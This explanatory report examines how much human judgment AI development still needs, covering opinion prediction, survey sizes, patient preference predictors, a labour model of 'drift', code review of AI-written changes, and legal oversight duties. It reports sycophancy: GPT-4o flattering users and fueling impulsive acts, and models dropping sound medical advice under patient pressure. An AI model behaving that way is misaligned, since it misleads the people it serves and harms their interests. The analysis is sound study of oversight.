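Even if no expert can find every mistake in a long research report, the person who asked for it can still say whether it's what they wanted. That judgment takes no special ability, and a model can't make it just by becoming more capable.

Human judgments can supply skill, information about what people want, or authority. When a patient is considering knee surgery, the surgeon uses skill to estimate how likely the operation is to work. The patient supplies information about what they want, such as whether a good chance of hiking again is worth three months of pain. The patient also has the authority to permit the operation, and the surgeon needs that permission however good the odds are.

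A more capable model can take over the surgeon's estimate, but it can learn the patient's wishes only by asking or by predicting them. The amount of human feedback it needs therefore depends partly on how good its predictions are. Even a perfect prediction that the patient would sign a consent form would not replace the signature, which gives the surgeon the authority to operate.

### Predicting the views of a group

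*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 sets of questions that people had already answered, from moral dilemmas to opinion surveys. Each model predicted what share of a group had picked each answer. A perfect prediction scored 100, and treating every answer as equally popular scored 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. If people split 80–20 between two answers, a score of 40 corresponds roughly to predicting 62–38.

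These models are all old, and newer ones probably do better. Scores rose steadily with model size and closely tracked scores on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning (a correlation of 0.94). So predicting opinions seems to be partly a skill that improves along with a model's other abilities. But letting models reason for longer didn't help, and they did worst with religious and ideological groups. Training models to follow instructions made them better on questions where most people agree and worse on questions that divide people.

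Opinions that change are a harder case. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,360 cases in which pollsters asked the same question in the same country in two different years. In France, for example, 46.5% of people in 2010 thought that the public cared too much about the environment and too little about jobs and the cost of living, compared with 17.4% in 2020.

Six models, including GPT-5.4, predicted the survey answers for each year. Where opinion had shifted, a model's predictions for the two years were both closer to the real answers from the same single year in 80–87% of cases. The models usually got the direction of large changes right but underestimated their size. Democracy was one of their best subjects when opinion was stable, and they predicted both years accurately 71% of the time, but that fell to 17% when opinion had shifted a lot. When the researchers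 didn't name a year, the models' predictions were closest to the newest survey less than half of the time.

Better models may learn to track past changes in opinion, but they can't infer from old text how opinion has changed since it was written. A model could look up a recent poll, but only if someone had already paid to survey people.

### How many people does a developer need to ask?

One popular way to replace a survey is to have a model play hundreds of imaginary respondents. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared this with asking the model directly for percentages. They tested GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, on 84 questions about American policy and 20 demographic groups. Asking for percentages was more accurate in 77% of cases, and the imaginary respondents agreed with each other far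 too often.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) estimated how many real people a model can stand in for. On American public opinion, GPT-4o could stand in for about 58. A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Generating a million imaginary respondents wouldn't reduce this error, because they would all share the model's bias. In predicting which mathematics questions middle-school students would get right, every model tested could stand in for about 20 students or fewer.

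To measure opinion on a yes-or-no question to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, a developer has to ask about

$$0.25 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}067$$

randomly chosen people. The ability of the developer's models doesn't appear in this formula. If a model can predict individual answers, the developer can use the predictions to adjust the results and ask fewer people, but the saving is modest unless the predictions are very good. With a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and real answers, the sample shrinks by a quarter, to about 800.

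Another shortcut is to measure a model's bias once and subtract it. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) works through an example in which researchers compare 500 human answers with a model's and find that the model overestimates people's interest in buying something by 0.12 points. But if those 500 people answered the question the developer cares about, their answers alone would give an estimate to within about 4 percentage points, and the model would add little. The method saves money only if the same correction works for other questions. *Synthetic social data* (2025) describes earlier research in which models' biases varied randomly from topic to topic, so developers might have to measure the bias again for each new subject.

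None of this needs much labor. If a developer surveyed 1,067 people in each of the 72 countries that Saha and colleagues covered, for half an hour each, the survey would take about 38,000 hours. That is less than a quarter of the hours Mercor's contractors seemed to work in one week in January 2026. Repeating the survey every month for a year would take less than three times that week's hours.

A finer breakdown would increase the work. Equally precise results for 20 groups in each country would take about 770,000 hours per round and cost $19 million at $25 an hour, or about 2% of what OpenAI expected to spend on experts and environments in 2025. A developer would have little reason to repeat the whole survey every month, because most opinions change slowly. Saha and colleagues classed only 21% of their cases as strong or very strong shifts, although the two surveys were often many years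 apart.

### Why OpenAI withdrew a model that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI had plenty of information about what its users liked but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to GPT-4o's training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday and began a full withdrawal the following Monday.

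OpenAI thinks several changes together caused the problem by weakening the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, a small group of users had tried the new version and liked it, but some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The company sided with the users and later called that decision "the wrong call".

More ratings wouldn't have helped. A million clicks can measure very precisely whether people like an answer when they read it, but people also want advice that turns out well, and clicks contain almost no information about that. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring that would mean going back to the same users weeks or months later, which would take longer but not necessarily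 require more raters.

OpenAI also promised to value hands-on testing more, and to block releases over concerns about a model's behavior even when its metrics look good. This probably increased OpenAI's demand for careful human judgment, but mostly from its own staff. The company also added tests for sycophancy. People have to design these tests, but a model can then run them on every new version.

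The problem hasn't gone away. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) measured how often models changed their medical advice during a conversation. By the fifth turn, they had switched in 14.5% of cases when the patient was neutral and in 45.3% when the patient favored an inferior option. The figures were almost the same when a caregiver asked on the patient's behalf. A model that gives in follows the patient's stated wish and neglects the more important one, which is presumably to get better.

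### Asking the public for principles

Developers can also ask people for general rules instead of ratings. The Model Spec, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's constitution, describes how OpenAI's models should behave. It has changed substantially since the first version in 2024, partly because of public feedback, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

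In total, participants ranked answers to between 5,000 and 20,000 prompts. At five minutes each (a guess), this would have taken 400 to 1,700 hours. At $25 an hour, it would have cost at most about $42,000, which is little for a document that shapes the behavior of every model OpenAI sells.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into proposed rules. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Model Spec and checked whether they would bring it closer to people's rankings. In the second, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice an indirect hint of suicide, an inference the automated method missed. But OpenAI expects the human method to become impractical as it consults more people. AI could therefore end up doing most of the interpretation,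 even if all the wishes come from people.

Participants told OpenAI what they wanted, but the company made all the decisions. It adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest because they conflicted with its principles or weren't feasible. Its reviewers also considered risks such as mass manipulation, which people ranking individual answers had little reason to think about. The company never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts might not offer enough legitimacy, and predicting people's wishes more accurately wouldn't solve that problem.

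### When a model knows a patient better than the family does

A patient who is unconscious and left no instructions is the hardest test of whether predicting what people want can replace asking them. In many countries, a relative is supposed to make the choice that the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this rule into a question of fact (what would the patient have chosen?) and a moral claim (that doctors should follow the answer).

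A model can already do better than some relatives on the question of fact. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their hearts stopped. Three versions of the model predicted this more accurately than people's own partners did, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. (How impressive this is depends on how many people want resuscitation. If 70% do, a rule that always answers yes would be about as accurate.)

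One of the three versions used only demographic data and still beat the partners. Many philosophers object that a prediction like this treats patients as typical members of a group and fails to respect them as individuals. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends the alternative of training a language model on data about the individual patient, such as the patient's writing.

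Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that this can't work as intended. If the patient's messages contain evidence of what they wanted, the family can read the messages. Otherwise, the model has to rely on what similar people want while sounding as though it knows the patient. The first half of the argument seems to overlook that a family might never find the three relevant sentences in 20 years of email. A model could find them and show them to the family without predicting anything.

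The evidence for the second half is better. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) examined how models predict people's personalities and found that many stayed close to the population average. Their average error could still be low because most people are fairly close to average. Earp and colleagues cite a more encouraging study, though it required interviewing people first. Using those interviews, a model predicted people's answers with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later.

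An unconscious patient can't confirm whether a prediction of what they want is right. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability. Each predictor therefore needs a sample of human answers, as an opinion survey does. These answers can also go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review finding that about 30% of patients change their minds about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways.

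### Permission can't be predicted, but people can delegate it

Most of the relatives interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* would still see a role for the family even if the predictor were 95% accurate. Of 26 people who had made decisions for patients, 21 liked the idea of a predictor, and the other five said they decided by the patient's best interests instead. But a common view was that relatives, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision gets made. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. These objections are about who decides, so greater accuracy wouldn't resolve them.

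The case is even clearer for patients who are awake. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* allows AI to suggest a patient's possible priorities, but not to replace the patient's own account when the patient can give one. The same applies when the public changes its mind after a survey. Even if a model correctly predicted that French voters had turned against a tax, the tax would still be due until parliament repealed it.

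But people can hand over authority in advance. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal in which a predictor fills in a form with a person's likely treatment choices, and the person corrects and approves the form while still healthy. A few minutes of the person's time could then cover any number of later decisions. Someone could even sign a form that tells doctors to follow the predictor.

So a better model can't replace authority, but this doesn't guarantee much work for anyone. Patients and users give permission for free, and company managers do it as part of their jobs. Developers would need to buy more human judgments only if they used these decisions to train or test models. (Laws that require a person to oversee decisions could create more work, but mostly outside training.)

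### The argument that demand never ends

Wishes and standards keep changing, so even a perfect record of them goes out of date. *No Last Mile*, by Ansari and colleagues, uses this in a formal argument that there will always be demand for human work on AI. It describes three causes of what it calls drift: a new version of a model can break a rubric that used to work, users can start asking for different things, and a company or government can change its rules.

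Their economic model divides workers into two groups. Most produce ordinary goods and services. The others do "structured human-data work", such as grading, writing rubrics, auditing and dealing with exceptions. Their work adds to a stock of AI capability, $k$, which makes the ordinary workers more productive. From one year to the next, the stock changes according to

$$k_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,k_t + \eta L_S$$

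where $L_S$ is the number of people maintaining AI, $\eta$ is the amount of capability each adds in a year, and $\delta$ is the share of existing capability that goes out of date. Capability is steady when additions equal losses, which means that $k = \eta L_S/\delta$.

Workers move between the two groups until an extra worker is equally valuable in either. If total output is $Y$ and there are $L_U$ ordinary workers, this happens when

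$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,Y}{L_U} = \frac{\eta\,\gamma\,Y}{k\,(r+\delta)}$$

The left side is what one more ordinary worker adds to output. The right side is the value of the capability that one more maintenance worker adds, including its benefits in later years. Substituting the steady value of $k$ gives the share of the workforce that maintains AI in the long run:

$$s^* = \frac{\gamma\delta}{\gamma\delta + (1-\alpha)(r+\delta)}$$

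- $\gamma$ is the percentage by which productivity rises when AI capability rises by 1%. A higher $\gamma$ makes maintenance more valuable.
- $\delta$ is the yearly rate of drift. If it is zero, capability lasts forever and nobody has to maintain it.
- $\alpha$ is the share of production that comes from capital, such as machines and buildings, so $1-\alpha$ is labor's share.
- $r$ is the yearly rate at which people discount future benefits. A higher $r$ makes maintenance less attractive, because some of its benefits arrive later.

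With $\gamma = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.165$, $\alpha = 0.365$ and $r = 0.04$, the numerator is 0.00825 and the denominator is 0.00825 + 0.635 × 0.205, or about 0.138, so the share is about 6.0%.

Ansari and colleagues drew 200,000 random combinations of values from ranges centered on these numbers and got a mean of 5.85%, with 80% of the results between 3.13% and 8.53%. In a workforce of about 160 million, like that of the United States, the mean would be more than nine million people. Mercor's revenue in June would have paid for about 7,500 full-time jobs. The two figures differ partly because the model covers auditing and exception handling throughout the economy, and AI developers would buy only some of that work.

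Ansari and colleagues have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Ali Ansari, the lead author, founded and runs micro1, which sells evaluations, RL environments and expert demonstrations, and two of the other three authors work there. Ansari (2026), in *Human data will be a $1 trillion/year market*, gave spending on human data a "non-zero probability" of eventually passing $1 trillion a year, which is a weak claim because almost any outcome has a non-zero probability.

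The model could still be right, but the 5.85% mostly reflects the range that Ansari and colleagues chose for $\gamma$, not a measurement. They describe that range as deliberately conservative. With the other values as above, a $\gamma$ of 0.02 gives a share of 2.5% and a $\gamma$ of 0.08 gives 9.2%. The speed of drift matters much less than one might expect. Raising $\delta$ from 0.08 to 0.25 raises the share only from 5.0% to 6.4%, because when capability goes out of date faster, each hour spent maintaining it is also worth less.

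### What if AI does some of the maintenance?

According to the theorem, if there is any drift at all, some people will always work on maintaining AI. But in the equation for $k$, only human labor adds to capability, so the model assumes from the start that AI can't maintain itself. Ansari makes much the same assumption in the essay about the trillion-dollar market.

The following extension is this reference's own calculation and is not in the paper. Suppose AI does maintenance work equal to that of a share $m$ of the workforce, for free, and that this work is just as good as people's. If $L$ is the whole workforce, steady capability becomes $k = \eta(L_S + mL)/\delta$. Workers still move until both kinds of work are equally valuable. Writing $s$ for the share of people who maintain AI, the condition is now

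$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1-s} = \frac{\gamma\delta}{(r+\delta)(s+m)}$$

and solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{\gamma\delta - (1-\alpha)(r+\delta)\,m}{\gamma\delta + (1-\alpha)(r+\delta)}$$

When $m$ is zero, this is the original formula. With the same values as before, the results are:

| AI's maintenance work, as a share of the workforce | People maintaining AI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% |
| 1% | 5.0% |
| 3% | 3.1% |
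| 5% | 1.3% |
| 6.3% or more | 0% |

Each percentage point of work by AI replaces about 0.94 points of work by people. Drift means that someone or something has to keep updating AI systems, but the rate of drift is the same in every row, including the last, at 16.5% a year, so drift alone doesn't guarantee any human work. If developers could buy unlimited maintenance from AI for less than people charge, the human share would be zero even if the AI's work weren't free.

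The result is very different if AI can help people with maintenance but can't do it alone. Suppose AI lets each worker maintain 20 times as much capability, so that $\eta$ rises twentyfold. The original formula for $s^*$ doesn't contain $\eta$, so the share of people doing this work stays at 6.0%. Each unit of maintenance takes less labor, and demand for maintenance rises twentyfold in response. This matches an elasticity of exactly 1 in the calculation of how assistance changes the hours people spend judging.

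Which case is more realistic probably depends on what the human contributes. Repairing a rubric that a software update has broken takes only skill, so AI should increasingly be able to do it alone. But somebody at a bank has to decide whether its chatbot should be more cautious about the loans it recommends. AI could then rewrite the rubrics and regrade thousands of old answers, so an hour of human work would accomplish much more than it used to.

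The bank probably wouldn't respond by making 20 times as many policy decisions, though, because it needs only so many policies. In the model, by contrast, 20 times as much capability always raises output by 16%, whatever the starting level. If the bank wants a fixed amount of maintenance and each hour of human work achieves 20 times as much, the hours fall by 95%.

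## Checking AI work after training

A bank that has settled its lending policy still has to check whether its chatbot follows that policy in thousands of conversations a day. The bank, not the AI developer, pays for this work, which only counts as human feedback if somebody later uses the results to train or test a model. But businesses hire the same lawyers, engineers and bankers that developers need for rubrics, so they compete with developers for their time. A reviewer who corrects a model's work also produces the kind of data that developers otherwise buy.

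There is a lot of this work. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed programmers at one large software company, and the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing code. If all 28,130 people who received the survey averaged eight hours, they would do about 225,000 hours a week. Mercor's contractors seemed to work 163,000 a week in January 2026. (Heavy reviewers were probably more likely to respond, so the true total may be lower.)

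### The review ratio

The review ratio is the number of hours that people spend checking each unit of AI work.

Suppose a company has 100 reviewers, who each spend 20 hours a week checking code, and its AI systems write 2,000 changes a week. Each change gets an hour. Output then grows tenfold, to 20,000 changes, while the number of reviewers grows by a fifth, to 120. The review ratio falls to

$$\frac{120 \times 20}{20{,}000} = 0.12 \text{ hours}$$

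or about 7 minutes per change, a fall of 88%. The company would need 1,000 reviewers to give every change an hour again. Yet total checking hours have gone up by 20%, so a falling review ratio doesn't mean that people have less checking to do.

A lower ratio might also be harmless if the work has improved. If the share of changes with a serious mistake falls from 10% to 1%, the company still has 200 such mistakes a week. But a reviewer who takes an hour per change and never misses anything would need 100 hours to find one, instead of 10. At $129 an hour, finding each mistake would cost $12,900 instead of $1,290. Better models make human checking look less worthwhile, even when the total number of mistakes hasn't fallen.

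### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). The article also reports a 45-fold rise in the amount of code each engineer contributes, which its headline loosely calls productivity. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct Claude and review its code instead of writing code themselves. If an engineer used to review code for one hour a day and now does it for six (both guesses), each line would still get only 13% as much human attention as before.

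The best measurements come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different company. In June 2025, the technology chief of this mid-sized software business told engineers to double their output with AI. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before they enter the product. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown 1.5-fold.

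For every 100 changes at the start, the reported percentages imply roughly the following:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |

People at this company reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, and the number that went through without human review rose ninefold. Both sides of the debate about demand could cite these figures. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment, which might follow a careful reading or none at all.

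The share of changes that reversed an earlier one, a common sign of a mistake, fell slightly. He, Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that this measure would miss many defects and later maintenance problems. Changes labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final decision, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the changes.

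Other evidence on speed and quality is mixed. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found one study in which the wait for review or approval got significantly longer, one in which it got significantly shorter, and one with no clear change. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which covers 22,000 programmers, reports much worse results, with the median review time rising fivefold and incidents per pull request more than tripling. Faros collects these data through the platform it sells to engineering teams, so it benefits if their managers are worried. The results may differ partly because the programmers used different AIs. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that the odds of a project later reversing a change ranged from 0.5 to 1.31 times a common baseline, depending on the agent.

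In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of programmers said keeping up with reviews was harder than before AI wrote code, and 22% said it was easier. About a quarter said that, at least half the time, the person who submitted a change couldn't explain or justify it. The reviewer may then be the first person to think seriously about the code. One interviewee described an AI fix that solved the problem it was meant to solve but would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their email. The team noticed this only after accepting the fix.

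AI reviewers didn't seem to solve the problem of keeping up with reviews. Most respondents said AI had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't. This is most likely because people with too much to review turn to AI for help.

Most reviewers (71%) also said their reviews had shifted toward larger questions, such as what a change is for and how it fits the design. These questions take longer to answer than whether a variable has the right name, and fewer people in a company can answer them. The market for training data has shifted toward expert work in the same way.

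### Science and publishing

Code can be checked with tests, but a scientist who gets 50 plausible hypotheses from a model may need months in a laboratory to find out which are true.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and a research group at MIT. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking AI output. The researchers conclude that as AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to experiments and checking.

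A shortage of human judgment is only part of that bottleneck. Cells take the same time to grow however many reviewers there are, so some of the new demand will be for laboratories and equipment.

Scientists also question only some of what a model gives them. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that they asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when a request needed more expertise. They may also have checked answers outside the chat, such as by reading the original papers.

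The shortage is easier to see in publishing. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them, and volunteers screen the submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. If the volunteers' total hours stayed the same, they had about half as much time for each paper. The September submissions also led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

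On October 1 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap. Submissions still rose, to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Four colleagues can still submit eight papers a month between them, and the rule doesn't limit the number of new submitters. Submissions might have risen even more without it.

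Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science on record now depends on how much time moderators have rather than on how much science people are doing. This describes the policy fairly. The alternatives were to find many more volunteers, let software do more of the screening, or let more bad papers through.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid most of the reading by writing a proof in a language such as Lean, so that a small program can check every step. If the program accepts the proof, it doesn't matter how long it is or whether a person or an AI wrote it.

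The program can't check whether the theorem is the one its author meant to prove. Some of Lean's conventions can surprise a newcomer. With natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, and so does any number divided by zero. A statement that looks like a famous open problem might therefore have a trivial loophole. Its conditions might also contradict each other, which would make the theorem true only because nothing satisfies them.

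People still have to read the statement and its definitions. If these are 200 lines long and the proof is 100,000, reviewers read 0.2% of the text. They can read even less if the definitions come from a library that others have already checked. The time people spend checking therefore depends on the number of new statements and hardly at all on the length of the proofs.

Programmers can use formal proof too, if they can say exactly what a program should do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, and somebody has to notice if that part is missing. Nobody knows how to write a specification for good legal advice or a pleasant chatbot.

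### Ways to deal with too much output

Most organizations can't prove their work correct, so they have to ration their reviewers' time. The company in the invented example has 2,400 hours of review time a week to check 20,000 changes, about 200 of which contain a serious mistake.

| Response | Human hours a week | If AI could write twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Spend an hour on every change | 20,000 | hours double |
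| Check a random 1,000 changes | 1,000 | no change |
| Let AI pick out 20% for people to check | 4,000 | hours double |
| Accept only as many changes as people can check | 2,400 | no change |
| Divide the available time equally | 2,400 | no change, but half the time for each |

Checking a random sample takes little work because, as with gold labels, the sample's size doesn't depend on the total. But it only measures how common mistakes are. Reviewers would find about ten of the 200 mistakes, and the other 190 would go into the product.

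Reviewers can catch far more mistakes if AI checks the work first and passes them the doubtful cases. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used simple clues, such as the size of a change and the types of file involved, to predict which of 33,707 AI-written changes would need the most work from reviewers. The 20% with the highest predictions included 69% of the changes that did need the most work. If mistakes were just as easy to predict (a generous assumption), the company would catch 138 of its 200, but it would need 4,000 hours and has only 2,400. This approach takes fewer hours per change, but total hours still grow with output unless the AI gets better at choosing which changes to pass on.

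Limiting AI output is the best option for human workers. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that if a person has to read every line, AI can produce only as much as people can review. The company would forgo 88% of what its AI could write. It would also be willing to pay a lot for another reviewer, because each extra hour of review would let it use one more change.

The last option is to accept less checking, or none. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of AI-written code is a dead end, because the reviews become a formality and the queue grows as fast as the AI's output. Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a software company, instructs its AI agents that people must not review code. By contrast, guidelines for Debian, a free operating system, require human review of every change.

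The company in the study by He, Agarwal and colleagues combined several of these. It did more human review in total, moved much of the work to AI, and late in the study began to approve some changes automatically. This mix seems likely to become the usual pattern, because no one has to decide openly how much checking is enough.

### Laws that require a person

Without a legal requirement, organizations may cut human checking as models improve. A law can prevent this by requiring that a person be responsible, however good the model is. Similarly, a surgeon needs a patient's signed consent even if everyone can predict that the patient will agree.

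Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

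Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

How much work this creates depends on how regulators read "effectively". Apart from the rule about matches, the article doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each decision. If high-risk systems made 100 million decisions a year in Europe and each check took two minutes (both figures are guesses), checking every decision would take about 3.3 million hours a year, while checking one in a thousand would take about 3,300.

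Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers every year, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster. If ten developers each needed 5,000 hours of auditing a year (another guess), the total would be 50,000 hours, which Mercor's contractors seemed to work in a little over two days. Audits therefore won't employ many people, though they could affect what developers do.

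### When the required person can't judge

A person required by law to oversee an AI system may not be able to tell when it is wrong. The law then adds hours of work without adding oversight. People are also prone to automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

The over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found among fact-checkers is one example. They also cite a review of earlier research in which people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, and people had more trouble contributing when the AI was better. Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but that may not help much, since a warning didn't help the fact-checkers.

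An overseer can even increase the number of mistakes. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 200 wrong. A tired overseer catches 5% of the mistakes, which is 10, and wrongly reverses 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which is 98. The total rises from 200 mistakes to 288. At two minutes a decision, the employer pays for 333 hours of this work.

The objection applies most strongly to a person who only clicks "approve". It is weaker when the overseer has something the system lacks, such as a conversation with the applicant, or the power to stop a system that has plainly gone wrong. A person needs no special expertise to stop a chatbot that has begun to insult customers.

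Employers can also make overseers think harder by requiring them to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite research in which over-reliance fell when people had to do this. But the person then has to repeat most of the task, which works against the main reason for using AI help. Meeting the purpose of the law may therefore take many more hours of oversight than meeting only its wording.

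An employer could test its overseers by planting known mistakes among the AI's real decisions and counting how many the overseers catch. Somebody would have to write those mistakes, and harder ones whenever a new model stopped making the old kind.
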